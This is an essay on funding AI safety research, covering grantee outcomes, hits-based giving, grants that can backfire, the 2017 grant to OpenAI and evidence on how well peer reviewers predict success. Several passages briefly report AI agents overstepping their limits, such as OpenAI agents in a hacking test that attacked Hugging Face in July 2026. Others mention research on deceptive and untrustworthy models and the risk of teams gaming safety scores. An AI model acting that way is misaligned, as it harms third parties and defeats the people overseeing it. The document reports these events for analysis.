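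The grant seems to have been for something else. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* probably describes the same grant, since the amount, year and university match. That grant supported two Stanford teachers who ran a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" and wanted to expand student research and start a speaker series. Its description doesn't mention MATS or any programme for training AI researchers. If this is the right grant, the funder backed promising people in a neglected area and got something it hadn't planned, which a closer look at the proposal could hardly have revealed. But a staff member investigated the grant and approved of it, so this success did pass vetting.

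MATS also cost far more than $250,000. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records another $1.5 million in January 2021. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists $23.6 million over two years from May 2025, although the wiki marks that entry as failing a source check. If the entry is right, the first grant was about 1% of the three combined, and its return looks astonishing only if the later grants get no credit for MATS's results.

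MATS's results are impressive, at least by its own figures. *Applying to MATS* reports more than 500 researchers since late 2021 and more than 160 papers. It also reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded organisations or research teams. Ryan Kidd of MATS specifies that these two percentages refer to alumni from before 2025.

It is harder to say how much of this MATS caused. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a 2024 survey in which 78% of respondents did alignment research, but only 46% of alumni answered. The survey therefore confirms about 36% of all alumni as alignment researchers, and what the 54% who didn't answer were doing is unknown. MATS warns that a later survey, with 123 respondents, leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. People who get through such a competitive selection might also have entered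 the field without MATS. The best evidence that MATS made a difference is probably the organisations that came out of it. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS".

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy, is another early bet that Coefficient is proud of. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two key outside groups to analyse the breach, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. Berger says Coefficient's early AI bets have "aged really well".

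In 2023, Redwood was an example of a bet that hadn't gone to plan. It had wanted to grow quickly and then decided to shrink, and Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, listed it among the experiences that might have made funders cautious. He thought it was mostly a success, partly because it had trained good researchers, but a funder counting successes at the time could easily have mistaken Redwood for a failure.

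### Counting the failures

A funder chose MATS and Redwood as examples after the results were known. Hazell, who worked at Coefficient until this year, says in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that small speculative grants helped create several organisations the field now relies on. He adds that many of the best wins are too sensitive to publish. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and they see even less of the failures.

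A project to count the hits of large foundations would have provided useful evidence. Its organisers planned to compare five hits-based funders with five that relied on strong evidence, judging 40 grants without knowing which funder had made them. They dropped the project in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000. The project would also have missed small early grants like the one behind MATS, because it sampled only from each funder's ten largest grants.

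Nuño Sempere did something similar on a smaller scale in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He looked at grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. The April round alone paid $875,150 to 21 grantees (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, mostly without contacting them, and compared what he found with what one could have expected from the grant.

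| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but the top two rows contain 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. If the six unknown cases all succeeded, the share of grants would be 74%. These unknowns are a serious problem because silence doesn't reliably indicate failure. Sempere first assumed it did, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

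He found the result a little disappointing but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The table can't really show that, because it measures success against expectations, and a cheap project with modest goals can meet them without being a hit. One of the grants that beat expectations was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere acknowledges that the real question is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure.

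Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better, which counts against the view that funders can't pick winners. A reviewer can check for this experience in an hour, but a funder who required it would mainly support people who could afford to work unpaid first.

Funders have also paid many people to learn alignment or move into it from another career. Some alignment researchers, including recipients of such grants, complain that little has come of them, though they give impressions rather than counts. Suppose a funder made 40 of these grants and had no hits. That would happen 13% of the time if the true hit rate were 5%, and 67% of the time if it were 1%. A funder who had thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about five to one. This would be a good reason to be more selective, provided the grantees had enough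 time to produce results. Defenders of early-career funding reply that a fair test would give people at least two years and demand less output at the start.

### Have safety funders been too cautious?

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn argued that funders should support many more new organisations. He had just started one himself, Apollo Research, and admitted that this made him biased. His main evidence was the number of strong applicants that existing organisations turned away. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them, depending on how much training they would need.

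Hobbhahn thought that little would be lost even if more than half the new organisations failed, because many of their staff would otherwise do no safety work, and they could later take their new skills elsewhere. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year of research, even if the group was fairly junior.

This is more expensive than it sounds, since five people at $200,000 each cost $1 million. To break even, the group needs a 20% chance of producing a success if a success is worth $5 million, as in the original example pool, but only about a 2.4% chance if it is worth $41 million. So Hobbhahn's case also depends on a few very large successes, or on the training being valuable when the research fails.

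Others objected that the field lacked good research agendas and experienced mentors, so more organisations would only spread the existing ones thinner. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new group can start by extending someone else's work. Another objection was that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value and will find jobs anyway. He replied that nobody can reliably identify them in advance. This is fair, but it supports wide funding only if a reasonable number of these exceptional researchers are just below the current cutoff.

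He later went much further in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, calling funders' spending "far too conservative" and proposing $1–50 billion a year across the field for the next two to three years. Much of the money would pay for AI systems to do safety research, through grants that could grow in steps from $5 million to more than $100 million.

Commenters worried mainly that a team could improve its safety score without making AI any safer, and that $100 million would give it a strong incentive to do so. Hobbhahn had already conceded that this might happen, and said that a funder should then stop the programme. One commenter pointed out that $100 million was a considerable share of all the money for reducing extreme risks from AI, so a grant that size ought to solve a considerable share of the problem. Someone replied that funders had enough money to make such grants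 without cutting anyone else's. Another commenter feared that each organisation would chase its own score in isolation, and preferred open collaboration.

The criticism that funders are too conservative applies less to the largest one than it used to. Coefficient Giving raised its technical AI safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and its award to Resolution is as large as anything Hobbhahn proposed for a single step. His earlier idea of giving many small, junior teams a year's funding has caught on less. BlueDot makes as many grants as he had in mind, but its average grant would pay for less than a month of one researcher's work at the rate he proposed.

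## What a bad grant can cost beyond the money

*High-risk high-reward philanthropy* uses figures from venture capital to argue that donors should accept many failures. In the best-performing venture funds, about 20% of investments produce 90% of the returns, and a larger share of investments lose money than in middling funds.

A commenter there objected that the essay treats "risk" as the risk of achieving nothing. A limited company is almost never worth less than zero to its shareholders, however much damage it does to everyone else. The essay also compares giving to prospecting for gold, where the least anyone can find is none, but a project meant to prevent a catastrophe can make one more likely.

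Suppose a $100,000 project has a 5% chance of doing $5 million of good and a 5% chance of doing $5 million of harm. An investor who could collect the gains and leave the harm to others would expect $250,000 back, so the project would be worth funding. A philanthropist has to count both, so the expected benefit is zero and the $100,000 is wasted. Doubling the size of both outcomes would double the investor's expected return, but the expected benefit to the philanthropist would still be zero.

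### Research that speeds up AI

Safety funders worry a lot about paying for research that makes AI more capable and leaves less time to make it safe. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes the model a better product, which attracts customers and investment.

The strongest candidate for a real example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, and companies used it to turn language models into useful assistants. Two managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, giving their personal views in an online discussion, named it as the main piece of safety research that may have backfired.

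One of them added that most capabilities advances by people from the safety community came from deliberate attempts to improve capabilities, not as side effects of safety research. The manager guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that helps only incidentally. If so, $100,000 of safety research speeds up capabilities about as much as $10,000 spent on them directly. Nobody has measured this ratio, and a single method could do far more damage than this average if every company adopted it.

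Funders also pay to train people who may later take jobs improving capabilities, but rejecting them can have the same result. The same manager knew of people who were interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic because they wanted a job close to safety with some job security, and this was what they could find. A funder who worries about where grantees will end up should also consider where applicants will go if they are rejected.

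Some critics think the harm is much more widespread. They argue that current alignment methods won't work on AI far more capable than people, so improving them mostly speeds up the development of that AI. Anyone who expects the methods to work on such AI will see the same grants as helpful, and a reviewer can't settle that disagreement by reading a proposal more carefully.

### Dangerous information and experiments

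A researcher who looks for weaknesses in AI systems may find one that helps attackers more than defenders, and nobody can take back a published result. A single funder can also pay for work that all the others refused as too dangerous, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

The best-known example comes from virology, where by 2011 two teams funded by the American government had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board asked the journals to withhold the details, then changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Scientists still disagree about whether the work was worth the risk. In AI safety, people who warn of this kind of harm mostly argue by analogy and don't point to a grant that caused it.

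An experiment can also do damage before anyone publishes the results. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI agents that were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI ran that test itself, but a grantee who tests models for dangerous abilities could cause similar trouble on a smaller scale.

A funder can often reduce these risks without rejecting the project. It can ask where the experiment will run, who will see the results first, and what the team would do if it found something dangerous. It can then make sticking to those answers a condition of the grant.

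### Damage to the field's reputation

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and many early funders of AI safety belonged to it or sympathized with it. Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, thinks some grants harm the whole movement as well as the donor. His example is research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. He worries that this research makes people think AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

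He still believes these grants are valuable in expectation, and wants a more varied group of funders to share the burden. Berger made a similar point to Smith, saying that being weird is a drawback but that supporting unpopular causes is a natural role for philanthropy. He also said that effective altruism's reputation had taken many hits. The most famous was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor. That damage came from a funder's own conduct, not from a bad grant.

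Nobody has measured how much an odd grant harms the field, but trying to avoid embarrassment can mean turning down promising projects. A Long-Term Future Fund manager said that legal or public-relations concerns had blocked a small number of grants the manager liked. For the most promising ones, someone at the fund tried to connect the applicant with another funder.

### Years spent on the wrong problem

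A grant uses up a researcher's time as well as the funder's money. Suppose each researcher in the example pool would otherwise have done $150,000 worth of useful safety work. The 200 grants then displace $30 million of work, equal to the entire net gain from funding the pool. That total includes the successful projects, because the people behind them also gave up other work. If the researchers would otherwise have worked outside AI safety, the field loses no safety work, though they may have given up good careers.

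A researcher commenting on *How to turn money into AI safety* wrote that someone taking on a one-year project may need a year of study first, and after two years away may have little chance of returning to their old career. Funders then offer another year of money at best. Another commenter thought the field had put too much early effort into decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which later went out of fashion. That loss of popularity is weak evidence of waste, since unfashionable research can still be right.

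A bad grant can also waste the time of researchers it didn't fund. A project that looks promising attracts them, and if it leads nowhere, the funder probably won't count the time they lost.

### Applicants who learn what funders like

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. In the same discussion, one commenter warned that a funder who pours money into a field without knowing what good work looks like will mainly teach people to impress the funder. Another said that people who want alignment funding probably try to get votes on the field's online forums and praise from well-known researchers, which reviewers then use to judge the work.

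The researcher who described the two lost years also said he had never seen field-building, such as writing a textbook or a course, decide whether someone got a grant or a job in alignment. So he avoided large projects of this kind, even when he thought they were probably the most important thing he could do. This is one person's experience, but an audit of funded projects would not reveal such losses, because the projects were never proposed.

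Someone else replied that stingy funders make the problem worse, because every rejection encourages an applicant to guess what the funder wants and change to match, whereas people with a guaranteed income could do what seemed best to them. Both sides may be right, because applicants have more reason to please reviewers when grants are large and when most applicants are rejected. Larger grants for the same number of people would therefore make the problem worse, while more grants of the same size might help.

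Suppose applicants with duds in the example pool learn to write proposals like those of applicants with hits, so the false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 40% while the hit rate stays at 70%. The funder now makes 83 grants and nets $26.7 million, less than the $30 million it would net by funding every proposal without review.

### Easy money and dishonest applicants

Generous funding with few checks also changes who applies, because it appeals most to the people the funder least wants. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose word gets around and 300 people with nothing to offer join the 200 original applicants. A funder who approves everyone now spends $50 million to get $50 million of value, which wipes out the gain. With the original review, the funder would approve about 60 of the newcomers and still net $24.5 million.

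This makes light review riskier as a lasting policy than as a one-off. A funder that approves applications with little review in a single round gets whoever happened to apply, but if it does so every year and everyone knows it, different people will apply.

One way to deter dishonest applicants, proposed in *How to turn money into AI safety*, is to pay less than the software industry, because a dishonest programmer could then earn more elsewhere. This should work fairly well against people with good job offers but does little to deter those without them. It also puts off honest applicants who have children or debts.

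Some people in the field say they have seen manipulative applicants win grants, but there is no public count of fraudulent AI safety grants. One commenter joked that a field without a fraud problem isn't giving away enough money. There's some truth in this, because preventing all fraud would probably cost more than the fraud itself.

### Many small harms or one large one

One dud that does $30 million of harm would cancel the gain from all ten hits in the example pool, even if the other 189 duds were harmless. The pool's break-even point of about $158,000 of harm per dud seems comfortable because it is more than each dud cost, but it is an average, so a single very harmful grant can reach it.

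Ordinary review protects against this only if the harmful project looks bad to reviewers. If they approve it 20% of the time, like any other dud, the expected harm falls to $6 million and the funder nets $24.5 million. But a dangerous project might score well on novelty, feasibility and track record, for example if a strong team proposes a new way to make models more capable. If reviewers approve it as often as they approve hits, the expected harm is $21 million and the funder nets about $9.5 million.

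A funder should therefore check for severe harm separately from quality, but it doesn't have to check every proposal. Suppose only 20 of the 200 proposals could plausibly do severe damage, including the harmful project and one of the hits. The funder spends $20,000 examining each of these 20. It rejects the harmful project 80% of the time, wrongly rejects each of the others 10% of the time, and funds the remaining 180 proposals without review. On average, it nets about $23.4 million after paying for the checks, compared with nothing if it skips them.

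This works only if the funder can tell which 20 proposals to examine. It can ask whether each proposal's kind of work could plausibly do severe damage, which is much easier than estimating the probability of disaster. No reviewer can reliably tell a 1 in 200 chance of doing $30 million of harm from a 1 in 2,000 chance, yet the first is enough to make an average proposal in the pool not worth funding, while the second hardly matters.

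A mathematician working on theory, or a student learning the basics of the field, usually has no way to do severe damage. Light review suits these grants even if most of them fail, provided the funder checks that the applicants are honest. A team that trains very capable models, tests whether they can help build weapons, or runs a national publicity campaign could do severe damage in several ways. For these projects, and for any grant that gives money or credibility to a leading AI company, a funder should look for potential harm before judging how promising the work is.

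### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy made the field's most disputed grant in March 2017, when it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then still a small nonprofit. *OpenAI general support* (2017) says Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership, in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and push for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems.

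Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only worked on safety. It was also willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large impact, which made the grant to OpenAI an example of hits-based giving. The grant was eight times the $3.75 million over three years that Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records for an alignment nonprofit.

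Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI drew criticism almost immediately. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, the main benefit to OpenAI was an endorsement as a safety project. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman also worried that presenting work on more capable AI as a path to safety would draw attention and money away from alignment groups.

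Others objected to the advice behind the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant, but disclosure didn't make the advice independent.

The criticism grew as OpenAI became one of the leading AI companies. Critics said the grant had helped it look safer than it was and had encouraged safety-minded people to work there. They also saw little sign that the board seat had worked. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. A defender replied that traders on prediction markets had thought he might well not return, so the failure doesn't show that a board seat was a hopeless idea in 2017.

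Moskovitz defended the grant in a forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. He put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started without it at "effectively 0%". Without the grant, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised money from investors before 2019. Or its first backers might have given more, since they had spoken of up to $1 billion. Moskovitz hopes the grant slowed AI progress and doubts that it sped it up.

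A critic in that thread compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. On those numbers, $30 million buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one success. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, the grant raises its chance from 63% to 73%. If it could afford 1,000, the grant makes almost no difference. Moskovitz rejected the comparison because he had seen another AI lab raise money on a good story and smaller achievements. But the comparison does show that the two sides disagree about how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere.

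In an interview with Patel (2023), *Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, but didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force overall. He thought it took the risks more seriously than whichever company would have taken its place. He also thought people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to influence early decisions.

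No one has measured the grant's effect, and both sides are guessing what would have happened without it. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review after three years, but people who later looked for a published version couldn't find one. Moskovitz says there may be legal limits on what anyone can share about the board, and that it is hard to show what difference one director made.

Before funding OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's staff visited it, met its leaders and talked to other AI labs and safety organisations. More vetting of this kind would probably have led to the same decision, but an adviser with no ties to OpenAI and some doubts about it might have changed the terms or size of the grant.

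### How grantmakers live with the risk

One would-be donor to the Long-Term Future Fund said they would send $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they weren't worried that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. A manager of the fund, again speaking in a personal capacity, replied that he couldn't promise the donation would do good. He doubted that *any* attempt to improve the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of turning out well.

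He thought the work could still be worth funding because a grantmaker makes many such bets. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the outcomes are independent, the grants have a 97% chance of doing more good than harm overall. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as whether more alignment researchers slow down the race to build AI, the chance is only 60%.

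The manager gave the same warning, that grants share a worldview and can fail together, and that one terrible grant could outweigh all the good ones. He thought he and his colleagues took the risk of advancing capabilities seriously, probably more so than other large funders. But he admitted that the fund hadn't tracked harmful grants well and couldn't list its ten worst, so it had no figures on how often its grants did harm.

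A commenter on *How to turn money into AI safety* argued that funders worry too much and should give away more money with less vetting, because most bad grants are neutral and weak research will be "mediocre and forgotten or ignored". This is probably right for small grants to individual researchers. One person working on theory for six months has few ways to do serious damage. The grants in the example pool are also small enough that $30 million would pay for 300 of them.

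Another commenter replied that mediocre work may not disappear, because the field has no reliable way to recognise it. Even the advocate of light vetting wanted funders to check that a project was about safety and not capabilities, and that the applicant wasn't a scammer.

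## How well reviewers predict which projects will succeed

In the example pool, reviewers approve 70% of hits and 20% of duds. No one seems to have measured these rates for alignment grants. The closest evidence comes from medical research and machine-learning conferences, where researchers have tested whether reviewers agree and whether their scores predict later results. Agreement is easier to measure, but reviewers who agree can still be wrong.

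### Agreement between reviewers

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research, has panels of scientists score its grant applications. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications and found no agreement about which applications were better. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), each reviewer consistently turned strengths and weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed in how they did this.

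Discussion doesn't seem to solve this. In an earlier experiment by the same group, panels met to discuss the applications and then scored them again. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. A funder could easily mistake one panel's consensus for a view that other panels would share.

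However, all the applications in the 2018 study eventually won funding, some only after revision, so the reviewers were comparing good applications with other good ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show how much this matters in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, using 72 applications to a biomedical programme with three reviewers each. They estimated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It was about 0.4 across all 72, but much lower among the top-scoring ones, and sometimes zero.

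Reviewers' scores are a weaker guide to quality when the proposals differ less in quality. Suppose the true quality of proposals has the same variance (a measure of spread) as the reviewers' errors. Half the variation in scores then reflects quality. If a funder keeps only the better proposals, and their quality has a tenth of the original variance, quality accounts for about 9% of the variation in their scores, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before.

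A narrow range of quality among the proposals can't explain all the disagreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had been rejected, and agreement was still low. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, began with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. The funders used three to five reviews per application, but would need to average 8 to 14 to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers conventionally call good.

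Specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. This may be because specialists notice more things to argue about, or because funders send them the hardest applications. Reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Correcting every score for harsh and lenient reviewers would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications, so training reviewers or replacing the harsh ones probably wouldn't help much.

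*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports more encouraging results, with high agreement among experts who assessed proposals for European research fellowships and training. But the level of agreement depends heavily on how it is measured. One of the Norwegian funders had both the smallest gaps between its reviewers' scores and the lowest reliability, because its reviewers gave most applications similar scores, which do little to help a funder choose between them.

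### Two committees and the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, in 2021. Committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%.

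In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. The committees agreed least on which papers were the very best. One chose 29 for a talk or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, barely more than expected by chance.

Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that decisions would be more arbitrary if the conference were more selective. If the committees had accepted about a third of papers instead of a quarter, they would have outperformed chance by the same margin.

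Medical reviewers show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because when most applications don't deserve funding, two reviewers who reject nearly everything will agree about most of the bad ones.

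Review can be useful even with numbers like these. Suppose a second committee with the same error rates judged the example pool, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would reject 72% of the 45 proposals that the first committee approved, which looks far worse than the NeurIPS result. But either committee would still find about three times as many hits as a funder who picked 45 proposals at random.

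High agreement between committees can also be misleading. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and so make the same bad decisions. They add that some variation in errors may be useful, because committees then don't all reject the same kind of paper.

Reviewers in the 2021 experiment also disagreed about which papers to flag for ethical review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. A funder who wants to examine dangerous projects more closely therefore shouldn't rely on ordinary reviewers to notice them.

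### Review scores and later results

Two economists tested whether NIH reviewers' scores predict results by following 137,215 grants that the agency funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants with similar applicants in the same field and year, those scored about ten percentile points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. So reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs, and it was especially useful for finding exceptional work.

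Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, since NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. The area under the curve for predicting above-average citations was 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Grants in the top 2% did better, but 17% of those with the best possible score had produced no citations.

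Both results can be right, because a group of high-scoring grants can do noticeably better on average even though the score barely helps a funder choose between two particular grants. The median grant in the full data had 116 citations, the mean was 291, and the standard deviation was 574, so a 15% difference is small compared with the variation between projects. The reanalysis also removed most of the weaker grants, which makes any score look less useful.

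Neither result settles how well reviewers find hits. Fang and colleagues tested whether scores could separate the upper half of grants from the lower half, but a hits-based funder cares about the top few per cent. The economists found that scores predicted the most-cited papers better than they predicted citations in general, but Wang's figure for predicting a top-decile paper at one NIH institute was only 0.52. Scores probably contain some information about hits, but much less than the 0.83 in the example pool implies.

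The 2014 NeurIPS conference is a useful test of reviewers' predictions because Cortes and Lawrence tracked both accepted and rejected papers. Seven years later, they found no significant correlation between review scores and citations among 414 accepted papers. Among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

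Most, but not all, of this evidence fits that conclusion. In the economists' data, scores were most informative among the best-scoring grants and did not predict the least-cited papers. NIH had already rejected most of the weak proposals, so the data contained few failures that reviewers could have spotted. A funder can still trust a rough division between weak and promising proposals more than an exact ranking of the promising ones. If it has money for 20 projects and 40 look promising, a third round of scoring will probably add little.

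The economists also found that about 1% of the grants had scores in the bottom half, but NIH staff had funded them anyway. These grants did better than expected from their scores. The group is small and staff chose it carefully, but its results are some evidence that an informed person can be right to overrule a panel.

### The penalty for new ideas

The case for speculative grants depends on whether reviewers are biased against the projects that could matter most. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested a related question at a leading medical school: whether reviewers give novel proposals lower ratings. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 expert reviewers and measured how far each proposal departed from existing research. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points.

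This modest penalty could change whether review is worthwhile. In the version of the example pool with one hit worth $41 million, that project might be one standard deviation more novel than the others. Its chance of approval under the strict bar would then fall from 70% to between 60% and 65%. That is below the break-even point of about 69%, so a funder with plenty of money would do better to fund everything. Under the looser bar, the project's chance of approval would stay above 85%, and review would still be worthwhile. A funder worried about this bias can therefore correct for much of it by approving more proposals.

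Boudreau and colleagues measured the scores reviewers gave, but not how the projects turned out. Some new ideas may deserve lower scores because they are less likely to work, and scoring them lower is a mistake only if reviewers underrate what those ideas are worth.

### Missing data on rejected projects

A funder can count the grants that failed, but it usually can't tell how many of the projects it rejected would have succeeded. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, for example, covers 2,063 applications but tracks results for only the 227 that were funded. American agencies have also withheld details of unsuccessful applications under exemptions in freedom-of-information law, partly to protect applicants' privacy.

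A funder therefore cannot work out a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from its own results. In the example pool, the funder sees seven hits among its 45 grants. It would see the same results if the 155 rejected proposals had contained 30 hits instead of three, although its reviewers would then have been worse than a lottery at finding hits.

One remedy is to follow rejected applicants. Cortes and Lawrence did this by searching for papers with similar titles and the same lead author, and found a little over half of the rejected submissions. Grant proposals are harder to trace because a project may change a lot or never happen. A short annual survey of applicants and asking other funders which projects they funded would help. But if a rejected project later succeeds with someone else's money, that shows only that the idea was good, and a project that disappears may have failed because it was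 rejected.

Funding a few rejected proposals at random avoids that problem, because the funder sees what those projects do with a grant. This costs little when money is plentiful and failed projects do no harm. The 155 rejected proposals in the example pool are worth about $97,000 each on average, so each random grant of $100,000 loses only about $3,000 in expected value. If money is scarce, the experiment costs far more, because each random grant displaces one of the 45 approved proposals, and even the lowest-scoring of those has an expected return of about $3 per dollar.

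The main weakness of testing reviewers by funding rejected proposals at random is that hits are rare. If the funder picked ten rejected proposals, it would have an 82% chance of finding none of the three hits. With 50 grants, costing $5 million, the chance would still be 31%. The funder would probably learn more per grant by choosing at random among proposals just below the funding cutoff, because more of them will be hits. It could also measure something more common than a hit, such as whether other researchers used the work. Several scientists, including Fang and colleagues, have proposed lotteries as a regular way to award grants, but even a small random sample would help test the reviewers.

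### Grantmakers' own forecasts

A funder can also learn from its investigators' forecasts, and Coefficient Giving asks its own investigators to make and track them. Two common ways to judge such forecasts are calibration and the Brier score. Calibration compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happened, so about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% should occur. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

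Good calibration doesn't mean that a forecaster can pick winners. Someone who gave every proposal in the example pool a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. The Brier score can mislead too when successes are rare:

| Forecaster in the example pool | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Says 50% for every proposal | 0.250 |
| Says 0% for every proposal | 0.050 |
| Says 5% for every proposal | 0.048 |
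| Says 16% for the 45 that pass review and 2% for the rest | 0.044 |

The last forecaster is far more useful than the one who says 5% every time, because funding the right 45 proposals triples the number of hits. Yet their Brier scores are almost the same. When successes are rare, a low score mostly reflects that rarity, so a funder should compare its forecasters with one who always predicts the average success rate.

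Small samples also make forecasting errors hard to detect. If 100 projects each had a forecast of 5% but a true chance of 10%, on average ten would succeed. But about one time in five, seven or fewer would succeed, which is close enough to the predicted five that the funder might not notice the error.

Forecasts also tend to be easiest to check when they concern the least important outcomes. A grantmaker can find out within a year whether a group has hired three researchers or published a paper, but may not learn for decades, if ever, whether its work reduced the risk from advanced AI. A grantmaker could predict hires and papers very well and still choose research that makes no difference. Checking forecasts can at least reveal some mistakes early, such as consistently expecting new organisations to grow faster than they do.

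### The optimizer's curse

Even a funder with no tendency towards optimism will overestimate the projects it chooses, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten proposals are each worth exactly $100,000, and the funder's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $50,000. The highest of the ten estimates will be about $177,000 on average. If the funder picks the proposal with the highest estimate, it will pick the one it overestimated most.

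The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and by more when the estimates are noisier. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the funder should keep this share of the gap between an estimate and the average:

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of the noise)

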